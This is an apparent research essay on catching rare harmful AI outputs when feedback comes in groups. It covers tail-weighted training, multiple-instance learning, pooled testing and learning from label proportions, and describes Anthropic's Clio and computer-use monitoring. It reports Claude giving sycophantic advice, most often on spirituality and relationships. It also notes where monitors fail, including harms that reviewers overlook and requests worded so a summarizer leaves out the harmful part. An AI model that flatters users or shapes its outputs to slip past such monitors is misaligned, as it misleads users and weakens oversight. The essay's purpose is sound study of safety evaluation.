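All of these tests depend on knowing how harmless outputs score, especially at the extremes. *Higher Criticism for Large-Scale Inference, Especially for Rare and Weak Effects* (Donoho and Jin, 2015) describes gene data in which the ordinary measurements often don't follow the distribution that theory predicts, which has to be corrected for before testing. Ratings of AI outputs probably have the same problem. If careless raters give a 0 to even a small share of harmless outputs, the mistaken 0s can outnumber the real failures. The scores don't have to be normally distributed, though. Higher criticism reaches the boundary in many other settings, according to *Statistical Limits of Sparse Mixture Detection* (2021), although it is unclear whether it does when each item has several scores.

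### When the worse model has the better average

So far the trouble has been noise, which more data would eventually overcome. But an average can favor the more dangerous model even when the developer knows it exactly. Suppose model A always scores 0.9. Model B scores 0.901, except that once in 10,000 outputs it does something terrible and scores −9. B's average is

0.9999 × 0.901 − 0.0001 × 9 ≈ 0.90001

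so B wins. Over 10 million outputs, choosing B gains about 100 points in total and causes 1,000 terrible outputs.

Whether this is a mistake depends on whether −9 accurately measures the harm of the failure on the same scale as the other scores. If it does, B does slightly more good overall, and someone who accepts the low-stakes argument should prefer it. But A would have the higher average if the failure scored −9.1, and nobody can judge the harm of a rare, severe failure that precisely. If the accurate score were −1,000, B's average would be about 0.80, and A would clearly be the better choice.

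People may therefore object to averages for different reasons. Some think the scores understate the worst harms, and correcting the scores would satisfy them. Others think no number of slightly better answers can make up for certain harms, such as a death. Correcting the scores doesn't answer that objection, because enough small gains can outweigh any finite penalty. Answering it requires a different way of combining the scores.

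### Weighting the tail

An obvious reply is to train on the worst outputs instead of the average. The usual measure for this is conditional value at risk (CVaR), which is the mean of the worst fraction α of outcomes. For a score Z, let VaR_α be the threshold below which a fraction α of the scores fall. Then

CVaR_α(Z) = E[Z | Z ≤ VaR_α(Z)]

When α is 1, this is the ordinary mean. As α gets smaller, the difference between models A and B becomes clear.

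| Outputs averaged | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| All | 0.90000 | 0.90001 |
| Worst 10% | 0.900 | 0.891 |
| Worst 1% | 0.900 | 0.802 |
| Worst 1 in 10,000 | 0.900 | −9.000 |

In *Risk-Averse Fine-tuning of Large Language Models*, Chaudhary, Dinesha and colleagues (2025) applied this idea to RLHF. They objected that earlier safety training limits the average harmfulness of a model's outputs, which lets good outputs offset bad ones. In their method, the model writes a batch of responses and a reward model scores each one. The algorithm first trains on the whole batch, so that the model also learns from successes, and then gradually narrows to the lowest-scoring responses.

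In one test, the researchers had GPT-2, a small model from 2019, complete movie reviews in a positive tone. On the most negative openings, the original model's continuations had an average sentiment score of −2.61. Ordinary RLHF raised this to −1.16, and the risk-averse version raised it to −0.44, though its text was slightly less fluent.

Using the same method, Liu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Risk-Conditioned Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models*, trained two versions of another small model to write less toxic text. One version learned from the worst 10% of its responses, the other from the worst 90%. Measured over the worst 80% of outputs, the two seemed nearly equal, with average toxicity of 0.086 and 0.094. Over the worst 20%, it was 0.105 for the first and 0.292 for the second. A developer who looked only at the broad average would have had little reason to choose between them. (The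 main aim of Liu and colleagues was a single model that lets its user set α after training, and it performed about as well as models trained separately for each level.)

Average harm and the harm in a model's worst outputs can differ in which model they favor. *Safe RLHF Beyond Expectation* (Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) compared a model trained to limit its average harm with one trained to improve the worst part of the distribution. An automatic cost model scored the second as *more* harmful on average but less harmful in the tail. The second model also gave safe responses 97% of the time, compared with 93% for the first. So the pattern of models A and B does occur in practice, although the same cost model was used for both training and scoring. When a separate AI judge compared the two models' answers to adversarial prompts from another benchmark, the tail-trained model won 29%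 of the comparisons, lost 25% and tied the rest. That is a small advantage given how much the results varied between training runs. The tail-trained model was also less helpful than the other model.

These experiments show that training can improve the worst tenth or fifth of a model's outputs, but that is far from the worst 1 in 10,000. Liu and colleagues trained and tested at values of α between 0.1 and 0.9. *Beyond Average Safety* (2026) tracks harm probability at various percentiles across 700 test prompts, up to the 99th, but only seven prompts lie above the 99th percentile.

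Data is the main obstacle to going further. An algorithm that trains only on the worst fraction α of its outputs discards the rest, and *Efficient Risk-Averse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) states that this reduces efficiency by a factor of 1/α. If α is 1 in 10,000, the developer has to generate and score 10,000 outputs for each one used in training. *Return Capping* (2025) and *Boosting CVaR Policy Optimization with Quantile Gradients* (2026) describe ways to speed up training by also learning from the outputs that would otherwise be discarded, but neither method provides examples of failures that are missing from the batch.

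Where an algorithm measures the tail also matters. Liu and colleagues take the worst responses to each prompt and then average over prompts. If a model behaves badly on only one prompt in 10,000, averaging over prompts still dilutes the failure. The Alignment Research Center worries about this kind of failure in its engineering assistant, which is safe on nearly every project.

For group-level feedback, the more basic difficulty is that tail training needs a score for each output. Another way to write CVaR makes the reason clear:

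CVaR_α(Z) = max over η of { η − (1/α) E[(η − Z)₊] }

Here η is a threshold, and (η − Z)₊ is how far an output falls below it, or zero if the output is above it. A very good output counts as zero, so it can't make up for a bad one. In a group average, the good outputs make up for the bad one before the algorithm receives the average.

If the example assistant's developer has individual scores for a million outputs and selects the lowest 100, they get exactly the 100 harmful ones. If they have only the averages of 10,000 groups and select the lowest 100 groups, about 6 of those contain a harmful output. The other 94 are clean groups that happened to score badly, and training on them would mostly teach the model to avoid harmless variation. Weighting the tail is therefore a good answer to the problem of averages when the developer can score outputs one at a time, but it does little otherwise.

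### A common failure behind a reassuring average

Averages can also hide failures that are not rare, if they are concentrated in one kind of conversation. Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026) sampled about 639,000 conversations, one per user, from March and April 2026. In about 38,000 of them, people wanted advice about their own lives, such as whether to take a job. An automatic grader checked whether Claude was sycophantic, for instance by agreeing that someone's partner was "definitely gaslighting" them after hearing only one side.

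Claude was sycophantic in 9% of the conversations where people sought advice, and Anthropic concluded that it mostly avoided sycophancy. But the rate was 38% in conversations about spirituality and 25% in those about relationships. Relationships made up 12% of the advice conversations, so by these rounded figures they accounted for about a third of the sycophantic ones. In the full sample, sycophantic relationship advice appeared in fewer than 1 conversation in 500. Removing it completely would barely affect an average over everything people use Claude for.

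The breakdown helped Anthropic decide what to fix. It chose relationships because they produced the most sycophantic conversations, although the rate for spirituality was higher. It then looked for what triggered the behavior and found that people pushed back against Claude more often in conversations about relationships. Claude was sycophantic in 18% of conversations with pushback and 9% of those without. The company wrote artificial conversations with the same patterns and used them to train its next models.

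In a test that started from real conversations where earlier models had been sycophantic, Claude Opus 4.7 was sycophantic about relationships half as often as Opus 4.6. It also improved on other topics. Much else changed between the two models, so Anthropic can't say how much of the improvement came from the new training data. An AI model graded the responses, and staff checked only a small part of its work.

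These rates are still group-level feedback. Anthropic found the problem by grouping conversations by topic, which worked because sycophancy varied so much between topics. A failure that occurred once in 10,000 conversations on every topic would have the same rate in all nine of Anthropic's categories, and harm aimed at a few users could be hidden by the average in any one of them.

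## The case for asking whether a group contains any harm

When a grader labels a group by whether it contains any harm, good outputs can't offset a harmful one as they can in a group average. On this view, averaging hides rare failures, and a developer can keep using large groups as long as the grader checks whether any output in them is harmful.

The average and the any-harm label are two ends of a range that Sabato and Tishby (2011), in *Multi-Instance Learning with Any Hypothesis Class*, describe mathematically. Give each output a harm score z_i between 0 and 1, and score the group by

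((1/k) Σ_i z_i^q)^(1/q)

When q is 1, this is the average. As q grows, the largest scores count for more. In the limit only the largest one counts, which gives the any-harm label if every z_i is 0 or 1. A group of 100 outputs with one harmful one scores 0.01 at q = 1, 0.1 at q = 2, 0.63 at q = 10 and 1 in the limit. (These figures, like those for the example assistant below, are illustrations.)

An any-harm label doesn't record how severe the harm is. Suppose the grader counts every rude or careless answer as harm, and such answers make up 1 in 100 outputs. Then 63% of groups of 100 get a "yes", and a group with a dangerous answer no longer stands out. So the definition of harm has to be narrow enough that most groups contain no harm.

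### Giving each output its group's label

Blum and Kalai (1998), in *A Note on Learning from Multiple-Instance Examples*, showed how to learn about single items from any-harm labels by turning the task into learning with one-sided noise, which theorists already knew how to handle. Each output is given its group's label. A harmful output therefore always gets a correct "yes", and a harmless output gets a wrong "yes" only if it shares a group with a harmful one. The noise is called one-sided because every error is a harmless output labeled "yes".

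If every output is an independent draw from the same distribution, each harmless output has the same chance of a wrong "yes":

η = 1 − (1 − p)^(k−1)

For the example assistant, η is just under 1%. In a million outputs, all 100 harmful ones get a "yes", and so do about 9,850 harmless ones. Only about 1 in 100 of the outputs with a "yes" is harmful, but if the labels are accurate, the developer can be sure that the roughly 990,000 outputs that get a "no" are harmless.

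A learning algorithm can tell harmful kinds of output from harmless ones because a harmful kind gets a "yes" every time and a harmless kind only 1% of the time. Suppose the assistant overstates the safe dose of a certain drug in ten of the million outputs. All ten get a "yes". The chance that ten harmless outputs of some other kind would all get a "yes" is about 1 in 10^20.

A fault that appears only twice is much harder to pick out. If the harmless outputs came in 500,000 kinds of two each, about 50 of those kinds would get a "yes" both times by chance. A fault that appears once can't be distinguished from the 9,850 harmless outputs. The labels therefore help identify failures that recur in a recognizable form. For a language model, this depends on whether the classifier can detect what differently worded failures have in common.

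The formal guarantee requires independent errors, but outputs in the same group share theirs. The simplest remedy is to use one output from each group, but that would leave the example developer with 10,000 outputs, about one of them harmful. In practice, using every output seems to work. Carbonneau and colleagues compared methods for classifying single items on 58 problems drawn from images, bird song and newsgroup posts. Of the two best methods, one gives each item its group's label, and the other starts that way and then revises the labels.

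Blum and Kalai's result is very general. According to Diochnos, Sloan and Turán (2012), every problem that theorists knew to be efficiently learnable from correct labels was also learnable with one-sided noise, though nobody had proved that this always holds. But "learnable" refers to a low error rate, and a classifier that calls everything harmless is wrong about only 1 in 10,000 of the example assistant's outputs.

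Sabato, Srebro and Tishby (2010), in *Reducing Label Complexity by Learning From Bags*, avoid this problem by comparing only classifiers that flag the right share of items. They consider someone who can form groups freely and pays the same for each label, whatever the group's size. The best size is then about 1/p, where p is the share of positive items. About 63% of such groups contain a positive item, so both answers are fairly likely and each label is informative.

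For the example assistant, that means groups of 10,000. By their formula, the bound on the number of labels falls to about 0.5% of the bound for individual labels, compared with about 12% for groups of 100. However, someone has to examine about 50 times as many outputs as with individual labels for groups of 10,000, and about 12 times as many for groups of 100.

The experiments varied the group size. In a space shuttle data set, 6.7% of items were positive and the formula gave a best size of about 14. The error was lowest near that size, and even groups of two did clearly better than single items. In a set of photographs, one in ten showed a face. Smaller groups worked better there when labels were few, and larger groups worked better when there were more.

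A developer can also skip the classifier and use the label as a penalty in reinforcement learning. Let y_i be 1 if output i is harmful and 0 otherwise. Averaged over whatever else might be in the group, the any-harm label is

E[max_j y_j | y_i] = η + (1 − p)^(k−1) y_i

The first term is the same for every output, so it drops out of the expected update, as the other outputs' rewards did for group averages. The second term is the penalty the output would have received on its own, multiplied by (1 − p)^(k−1). That factor is 0.99 for groups of 100, 0.37 for groups of 10,000, and about 0.00005 for groups of 100,000. It is so small for the largest groups because almost all of them contain some harm, so the label is nearly always "yes".

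### When the groups are not random

Random batches fit Blum and Kalai's assumption that the items in a group are independent, but one user's conversations or the steps of one task don't. Sabato and Tishby call the assumption "very limiting" and give a simple case where learning about single items is impossible. If every group contains both a positive and a negative item, every group's label is "yes", so the labels can't be used to tell the two kinds of item apart.

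For groups of any kind, the number of labeled groups needed to learn to classify whole groups provably grows only with the logarithm of the group size. This helps a developer who wants to know which batches contain harm, but the guarantee doesn't extend to classifying single outputs.

Doran and Ray (2016), in *Multiple-Instance Learning from Distributions*, found a weaker condition that allows learning about single items. Every harmless item has to appear in a clean group at least some fraction γ of the time. Their example is an algorithm that learns to recognize spoons from photographs labeled only "spoon" or "no spoon". If spoons and forks always appear together, the algorithm can't determine which of them the label refers to. A few photographs of forks alone, labeled "no spoon", would show that it doesn't refer to forks.

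Let c(x) be the chance that a group contains a harmful item, given that item x came from it. A harmful item has c(x) = 1, and under Doran and Ray's condition a harmless one has c(x) of at most 1 − γ. Any method that estimates c(x) well enough will therefore rank harmful items above harmless ones. An ordinary classifier estimates c(x) when it is trained with each item given its group's label, and tests on 55 data sets supported the prediction that such classifiers can rank items well.

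Suppose each group is one user's conversations, and users who get a harmful answer always start with a harmless role-play that nobody else requests. The role-play is then the fork, and a classifier may learn to flag it. If the developer instead mixes outputs from many users into random groups and has those groups labeled, γ is (1 − p)^(k−1), or 0.99 for the example assistant, and the problem goes away. But mixing doesn't help if the label is, say, a user's complaint about a whole session, because a random group isn't a session that any user had.

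Members of a group can also share irrelevant features. Patches of tissue from one microscope slide all have the same stain, so a classifier might learn to recognize the stain instead of the cancer. *Multi-Instance Causal Representation Learning for Instance Label Prediction and Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) tries to separate irrelevant features from relevant ones. It notes that accurate learning about single items is possible in theory, but that results in practice were still far behind those of classifiers trained on item labels.

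### One harmful output among a hundred

The example assistant has a witness rate of 1%, meaning one harmful output in a positive group of 100. Such a low rate makes it hard to train a neural network on group labels. The network scores each output, then combines the scores into one prediction for the group, a step called pooling.

The simplest choice is mean pooling, which averages the outputs' probabilities of harm. If the network gives the harmful output a probability of 0.99 and each of the others 0.01, the group's score is about 0.02. A clean group scores 0.01, so the harmful output raises the group's score by only about 0.01, even though the network has identified it.

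Max pooling takes the highest score, so the same group scores 0.99. Jia and colleagues point out that it assigns all the credit to a single item, which can make training unstable. Early in training, the highest score may well belong to a harmless output, and a "yes" then trains the network to score that output even higher. False alarms also accumulate, so a network that wrongly flags 1 in 1,000 harmless outputs will flag about 9.5% of clean groups of 100.

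Attention pooling is a compromise in which the network learns how much weight to give each output. If ω_i is the attention score of output i, its weight is

a_i = exp(ω_i) / Σ_j exp(ω_j)

A lone harmful output in a group of 100 gets half the weight if its attention score exceeds the others by ln 99, or about 4.6. In a group of 10,000, the gap has to be about 9.2. So attention can undo the dilution, but the network must learn to produce a larger gap as the group grows.

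Attention often doesn't learn to put its weight on the items that made the group positive, and nothing in the formula forces it to. *Sm* (2024), a paper on medical images, compared the attention values of several methods with the true labels of individual items. Two methods gave low values to positive and negative items alike, and another gave fairly high values to both. The paper's remedy, attention that varies smoothly across an image, helped, but a batch of unrelated outputs has no neighboring regions to smooth over.

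Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2022), in *Multiple Instance Learning via Iterative Self-Paced Supervised Contrastive Learning*, measured how well a model performs as the witness rate falls. They used 400 microscope slides of lymph nodes, each labeled as containing cancer or not and cut into about 625 tiles on average. They varied the witness rate by removing some of the healthy or cancerous tiles. The table shows the percent chance that the model scored a random slide with cancer above a random slide without it. Guessing would give 50.

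| Witness rate | Standard image features | Features refined using slide labels | Features refined using tile labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| 71.2% | 94.5 | 97.6 | 99.1 |
| 23.5% | 90.4 | 95.4 | 97.7 |
| 10.9% (original data) | 85.4 | 94.3 | 98.7 |
| 5.8% | 82.5 | 88.5 | 91.8 |
| 4.1% | 78.2 | 86.0 | 88.0 |

The method in the third column first trains a model on slide labels and uses it to predict each tile's label. It then improves the image features using the most confident predictions, together with the tiles from healthy slides, whose labels are certain, and repeats the process. This recovered much of the performance lost by not having tile labels. At a witness rate of 4.1%, though, even a model trained with tile labels reached only 88.0, so part of the drop probably comes from each slide containing so little cancer.

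The features mattered more than the pooling method. With standard features, max pooling scored 86.7 and a common form of attention pooling scored 79.5. With the refined features, both scored between 94 and 95.

Carbonneau and colleagues ran a similar test on 16 methods, with groups of 20 printed letters and 100 groups for training. Every method did worse as the witness rate fell. At low rates, a method that represents each positive group by its single most suspicious item was clearly the best at classifying groups. With groups of 100 simulated particle collisions, two methods that compare whole groups did better, so the best method for low witness rates depends on the data.

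None of these experiments comes close to a harm rate of 1 in 10,000, and even recent tests are much easier. Several tests in *In-Context Multiple Instance Learning* (2026) use groups of 10 with two positive items in each positive group, and in at least one of them half the groups are positive. For the example assistant, the witness rate is 20 times lower and only 1% of groups are positive.

A mediocre classifier of single outputs can still be useful once a group label has narrowed the search. On the original slides, the refined model of Liu, Zhu and colleagues ranked a random cancerous tile above a random healthy one 96.7% of the time. If a classifier did equally well on the example assistant's outputs, about 33,000 harmless outputs in the million would rank above a typical harmful one, which is too many to read. In a positive group of 100, only about three would, so someone who read the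 group from the most suspicious output downward would find the harmful one after four or five outputs on average, instead of about 50.

### Pooled testing

A developer can also locate the harmful outputs without training anything. In 1943, the economist Robert Dorfman proposed a cheaper way to screen US Army recruits for syphilis. The laboratory mixes blood from several recruits and tests the mixture. If the result is negative, none of them has syphilis. If it is positive, the laboratory tests each recruit separately.

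With groups of k, the first round takes 1/k tests per person. A group is positive with probability 1 − (1 − p)^k, which is about kp when kp is small, and each member then needs one more test. The expected number of tests per person is therefore about

T = 1/k + kp

Larger groups make the first term smaller and the second larger. Setting the derivative, −1/k² + p, to zero gives k = 1/√p and T = 2√p. At a harm rate of 1 in 10,000, the best group size is 100, which requires 0.02 tests per output. A million outputs then need about 10,000 group tests and 10,000 retests. If harm were 100 times rarer, the best size would be 1,000, which would require 0.002 tests per output.

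How much better could any scheme do? A yes-or-no test yields at most one bit of information, and the information needed to say which outputs are harmful is, per output,

H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

For the example assistant this is about 0.0015 bits, so no scheme can find all the harmful outputs with fewer than about 1,500 tests per million outputs on average. Dorfman's method takes about 14 times as many because 99% of its group tests come back negative, so each test yields only about 0.08 bits.

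A developer could get close to the limit by starting with groups of about 8,000, which are positive roughly half of the time. When a group is positive, the developer tests half of it, then half of whichever half contains the harm, and so on, isolating one harmful output in 13 steps. The developer then puts any outputs that are still unclear back in the pool and continues. This takes about 1,500 tests for the million outputs.

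These savings assume that a test takes the same amount of work however large the group is. This is roughly true of blood samples. Sabato and colleagues give other examples, such as a chemical experiment on many samples at once, or a person glancing at a grid of photographs to see whether any shows a face. In software, one run of a test suite can check 100 code changes together and fail if any of them breaks the program.

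Dorfman's method doesn't reduce the amount of reading, because a reviewer has to read all 100 answers to check a group of 100. The reviewer would read all million outputs once and about 10,000 of them a second time, slightly more than if they had judged each output separately. An AI judge would use fewer tokens (word fragments) because it reads the instructions once per group instead of once per output. If the instructions take 2,000 tokens and an output takes 500, judging outputs singly takes 2,500 tokens each. Judging them in groups of 100 takes about 545 each, including retests, which is a useful reduction but far less than fiftyfold.

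### What if the reviewer misses one?

A more serious objection is that someone who reads 100 answers in a row may overlook the harmful one. Sabato and colleagues assumed that a label is equally reliable for a group of any size, and left errors that depend on group size for future work. This may be the most important assumption for AI judges that read long batches.

Suppose a reviewer always catches a harmful output when reading it by itself, but catches the only harmful output in a group of k with probability 100/(99 + k), a formula invented for illustration. That probability is 92% for groups of 10 and 50% for groups of 100. The table shows what Dorfman's method would then find in a million of the example assistant's outputs.

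| Group size | Tests, including retests | Harmful outputs found, out of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000,000 | 100 |
| 10 | 101,000 | 92 |
| 100 | 15,000 | 50 |
| 1,000 | 10,000 | 10 |

With groups of 100, the method takes 15,000 tests instead of the 20,000 it would take with a perfect reviewer, because a missed group triggers no retests. A developer who tracked only the number of tests and the number of flagged groups could conclude that the model was improving when the reviewer was getting worse.

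A second pass over newly shuffled groups would raise the number found from 50 to about 75 and bring the total to fewer than 30,000 tests. But this works only if the misses are due to chance. If the reviewer overlooks an output because the harm is subtle, they will probably overlook it again in any group large enough to make them skim.

The developer can measure the problem by planting outputs known to be harmful and counting how many the reviewer catches. Planting a hundred, each in a different group, would give the catch rate to within about 10 percentage points. The measured rate may be too high, because real failures can be less obvious than the ones a developer thinks of.

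False alarms mostly cost money. If the reviewer mistakes 1 in 1,000 harmless outputs for a harmful one, about 9.5% of clean groups of 100 need retests. For a reviewer that catches every harmful output, this raises the total from 20,000 tests to about 114,000, still far fewer than a million.

Misses do less damage when the labels are used to train a classifier. If the reviewer misses half the harmful outputs at random, a harmful kind of output still gets a "yes" about half the time, while a harmless kind gets one only about 0.5% of the time. That difference is easily enough for the classifier to learn a recurring fault. But if the reviewer never notices a certain kind of harm, outputs with that harm get the same labels as harmless ones, and no amount of data will reveal it.

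### How Anthropic reads usage in groups

Some harm is visible *only* in a group. *Increasing Information Extraction in Low-Signal Regimes via Multiple Instance Learning* (2025), a paper on particle physics, explains why. If the evidence from each of N events averages μ, with a standard deviation of σ, the strength of the group's signal relative to its noise is

√N |μ| / σ

If 1,000 conversations each differ from normal by only a fifth of a standard deviation, nobody could pick out one of them, but together they are about 6 standard deviations from normal. This works because every conversation adds to the signal, so a larger group does not make a lone harmful output easier to detect.

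Clio is built to find such shared patterns. It extracts attributes, such as the topic, from each conversation, converts a description of one attribute into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and groups conversations with similar numbers. An AI model then reads a sample from each cluster and writes a title and summary. Clio arranges the clusters in a hierarchy so analysts can move from broad categories to specific ones.

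Tamkin and colleagues say that, for safety work, Anthropic switches off Clio's minimum cluster size and lets a small number of authorized staff trace results back to accounts. In the spam network Clio exposed, many accounts had asked Claude for search keywords on the same topic. Clio also found many accounts using the same complex prompt for sexual role-play. In a third case, the people behind unusual traffic from several accounts were reselling access to Claude.

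Tamkin and colleagues tested Clio on 19,476 artificial conversations with known topics. It put 94% of them in the right category, compared with 5% for random guessing. That is accurate enough to describe what people use a model for, but the 6% error rate is 600 times the example assistant's harm rate. The test also measured only how well Clio sorts conversations by topic, not how well it detects harm.

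They also used Clio to look for weaknesses in Anthropic's safety classifiers. An AI model rated conversations from 1 to 5 for how concerning they were, and the researchers compared each cluster's average rating with the share of its conversations that the classifiers had flagged. The two mostly agreed, with a correlation of 0.71. But the classifiers flagged only 31% of conversations in a cluster of unrestrained role-play on sensitive themes, and often missed translations of sexually explicit text. They also wrongly flagged résumé advice and statistics for Dungeons & Dragons monsters.

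All of these were patterns across many conversations. Tamkin and colleagues say that Clio is "not useful" for rare patterns such as a single example of extreme misuse, and that it can't prove the absence of a behavior. Clio summarizes a cluster by the themes its sampled conversations share, so one dangerous conversation among thousands will probably not be sampled, and would not count as a common theme if it were. In this respect, a Clio summary is more like a group average than an any-harm label.

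Anthropic's other system comes closer to asking whether a group contains any harm. *Monitoring computer use via hierarchical summarization* (Sumers, Agarwal and colleagues, February 2025) described it after Anthropic released a version of Claude that could operate a computer. An AI model first condenses each interaction, which may run to hundreds of thousands of tokens, into a few hundred. A second step combines hundreds of these summaries, usually from one user, into a report that rates the potential harm and cites particular interactions, which a human reviewer can check.

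This is similar to pooled testing, with a group verdict followed by a closer look at selected members. Because the interactions are condensed first, the model never has to judge hundreds of full transcripts at once. Reviewers read a random sample of the user's prompts as well as the cited ones, so they have some chance of noticing harm that the report didn't mention.

The system can catch harm that is spread over many interactions. One click on a website button might be an innocent software test, but thousands of clicks might be a scheme to defraud advertisers. The system can also catch harms that aren't on its list, because it is instructed to flag anything overtly harmful. For example, it flagged attempts to buy ingredients for explosives. Apart from known testers, the worst misuse it had found was a limited amount of advertising spam on online marketplaces.

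Anthropic staff compared a varied sample of the first-stage summaries with the original interactions. They judged 96% of the summaries accurate enough, and 98% complete enough, to decide whether the interaction was harmful. Sumers and colleagues give no error rates for the reports on users, saying only that they were "highly reliable indicators of usage patterns".

Whether it is acceptable for one summary in 50 to be incomplete depends on which interactions are affected. If the omissions are random, about 98 of every 100 harmful interactions reach the second stage. But someone who knew how the summarizer worked might be able to phrase a request so that the summary left out the harmful part every time. Anthropic keeps the summarizer's exact instructions secret to make such attacks harder.

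## Can a model's individual faults be learned from group counts?

The three views differ first on whether a developer can train a detector of single harmful outputs when counts are the only feedback on harm. A count of one harmful output in a group of 100 doesn't show which output it was. But the developer also has the text of every output, and a kind of output that keeps appearing in groups with harm will eventually stand out, so counts need not hide rare harmful outputs as averages do. Research on learning from label proportions covers how much data this takes. That research is mostly about privacy and advertising, not alignment, and the calculations for the example assistant don't come from it.

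### Matching the counts

The obvious method, proportion matching, trains a classifier until the number of harmful outputs it predicts in each group matches the reported count. *On Learning from Label Proportions* (Yu, Choromanski and colleagues, 2014) showed that the number of groups needed to predict counts well grows at most with the logarithm of the group size. But as with any-harm labels, a classifier that is right about groups can be wrong about single outputs. For example, if half the outputs in every group are harmful, a classifier that gets every output wrong still matches every count.

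A version of this problem also arises when harm is rare. If a fraction η of a group's items differ from the majority, a classifier that matches the count can still be wrong about a fraction 2η of the items. In a group of 100 outputs with one harmful output, it can make two errors by missing the harmful output and flagging a harmless one.

Random groups make this mistake hard to sustain. A classifier that flags the wrong output in one group will flag similar outputs in clean groups, where its count will be wrong. Li, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Optimistic Rates for Learning from Label Proportions*, proved that proportion matching works on random groups if one of the candidate rules labels every output correctly. Their proof relies on odd and even numbers. If a group contains an odd number of outputs that a rule gets wrong, the rule's count can't equal the true count. A rule that is wrong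 about a fraction L of outputs therefore gives the wrong count in at least this fraction of groups:

1/2 − (1/2)(1 − 2L)^k

If a rule misclassifies 1 output in 10,000, about 1% of the counts from groups of 100 will contradict it. That is about ten contradictions in a thousand counts.

If no candidate is perfect, proportion matching can fail badly. Li and colleagues give a case where the amount of data it needs grows exponentially with the group size. They also show that common versions, such as minimizing the squared difference between predicted and true proportions, may never get close to the best rule. A short calculation shows how this can happen. Let d be 1 for a false alarm, −1 for a miss and 0 for a correct prediction. In random groups, the expected squared difference between the predicted and true counts is

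E[(Σ d_i)²] = k E[d²] + k(k − 1)(E[d])²

The first term measures how many errors the rule makes. The second penalizes an imbalance between misses and false alarms, and it grows faster with k. Suppose 1 in 100 outputs is harmful. Rule A catches all of them and also flags 1% of outputs by mistake. Rule B misses three quarters of the harmful outputs and flags the same number of harmless ones. B makes 50% more errors than A and is nearly useless for safety, but its misses and false alarms cancel out on average. In groups of 100, the expected squared difference is 1.5 for B and 1.99 for A, so proportion matching ranks B above A.

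### Turning a count into labels

Busa-Fekete, Choi and colleagues (2023), in *Easy Learning from Label Proportions*, introduced a correction called EasyLLP that avoids this bias. Let a be the observed fraction of harmful outputs in a group. They start from a crude idea, which is to label each member "harmful" at random with probability a. In a group of 100 with one harmful output, that output would get the right label only 1% of the time. But the errors follow a known pattern, so a formula can correct for them. Replacing the random draw with its average, and then correcting, gives every member of the group the label

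k(a − p) + p

Here p is the overall harm rate, which the developer can estimate by averaging the counts.

This label is right on average. The group's total, ka, is the output's own label y plus the labels of the other k − 1 members. In a random group those others contribute (k − 1)p on average, so the expected label is

y + (k − 1)p − kp + p = y

For the example assistant, one harmful output in a group of 100 gives all 100 members a label of

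100(0.01 − 0.0001) + 0.0001 ≈ 0.99

A harmless output gets about −0.01 when its group is clean, which happens about 99% of the time, and 0.99 otherwise, so it averages zero. A harmful output usually gets 0.99, but it occasionally shares a group with another harmful output and gets 1.99, so it averages 1.

It doesn't matter that these labels fall outside the range from 0 to 1. If h is the detector's prediction, its loss on a yes-or-no label y can always be written as

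ℓ(h, y) = ℓ(h, 0) + y [ℓ(h, 1) − ℓ(h, 0)]

The loss is linear in the label y, so labels that are correct on average give a loss that is correct on average. A developer can therefore use such labels with almost any training method.

At the assistant's harm rate, the labels are almost the same as any-harm labels lowered by 0.01, so counting harmful outputs adds little until groups are large enough to contain several of them.

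The labels are noisy because each one also reflects the other members of the group. The variance grows roughly as k² with the random draws and as kp(1 − p) with the averaged version. For groups of 100, the latter is 25 if half of all items are positive, but only 0.01 at the assistant's harm rate. Busa-Fekete and colleagues point out that very skewed data make the problem easier in this respect, because most counts describe most of their group correctly.

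### How much data the counts require

The permitted excess error, b, is how much worse the learned rule may be than the best candidate. The table gives the approximate number of outputs needed, ignoring constants, logarithms and the complexity of the candidate set. The numbers in brackets are for groups of 100 and b = 0.01.

| Result | The true rule is a candidate | It may not be |
|---|---|---|
| Individual labels, for comparison | 1/b (100) | 1/b² (10,000) |
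| Busa-Fekete and colleagues, 2023 | k²/b² (100 million) | k²/b² (100 million) |
| Li and colleagues, 2024 | k³/b (100 million) | k³/b² (10 billion) |
| Busa-Fekete and colleagues, 2025 | k/b (10,000) | k/b² (1 million) |

Li and colleagues assume a true rule that never makes a mistake. The 2025 results allow some randomness in the labels and require only a candidate that gives the correct probability of harm for each output. These results apply to squared loss, whereas EasyLLP works with any bounded loss.

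Applebaum and colleagues extended the 2025 rates to many other losses, including the log loss that developers often use to train neural networks. Their method shows where the improvement comes from. Let D(x) = ℓ(h(x), 1) − ℓ(h(x), 0), which is how much worse the detector's prediction would look if output x turned out to be harmful. It is low for outputs the detector already suspects. They estimate the detector's loss from one group as

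E[ℓ(h(x), 0) + p D(x)] + (a − p)(Σ_i D(x_i) − k E[D(x)])

The developer can compute the first part from unlabeled outputs and the overall harm rate. It equals the expected loss if harm were unrelated to the detector's predictions. The second part lowers the estimate when groups with more harm than average also contain more outputs that the detector predicts are harmful. Because this part uses only differences from the average, its variance doesn't grow with group size.

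Busa-Fekete and colleagues saw the same effect in a simulation of their 2025 method. The variance of its loss estimate stayed near 0.034 for most group sizes and reached 0.055 for groups of 256, while the variance of the two older estimates grew in proportion to the group size.

Applebaum and colleagues also cover labels with several classes. If graders rate severity from 0 to 4, for example, a group's feedback could be the number of outputs at each level or only the sum of the ratings. The guaranteed error grows with the square of the number of classes if the feedback is only the sum, but often doesn't depend on the number of classes if the feedback includes the count at each level.

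### Choosing between two rules

The 2025 paper also proves that k/b is the best possible rate in general, using a problem with just two candidate rules, one of which is true. Here b is the average squared difference between their predictions. For rules that only say yes or no, this is the share of outputs on which they disagree. Let Δ be the difference between the overall harm rates the rules predict. Choosing the true rule takes about

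min(1/Δ², k/b)

outputs. If the rules predict clearly different harm rates, the total count is enough to choose between them and grouping costs nothing. The hardest case is Δ = 0, where both rules flag equal shares of outputs. The algorithm then has to go through the groups one at a time, see which rule predicted more harm in each, and check whether the actual count was above or below the midpoint between the two predictions.

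The proof of the limit uses an example very unlike rare harm, in which half of all items are positive and the rules disagree about which of two kinds of item is slightly more likely to be positive. In a group of 100, chance alone moves the count by about 5, which hides most of the difference.

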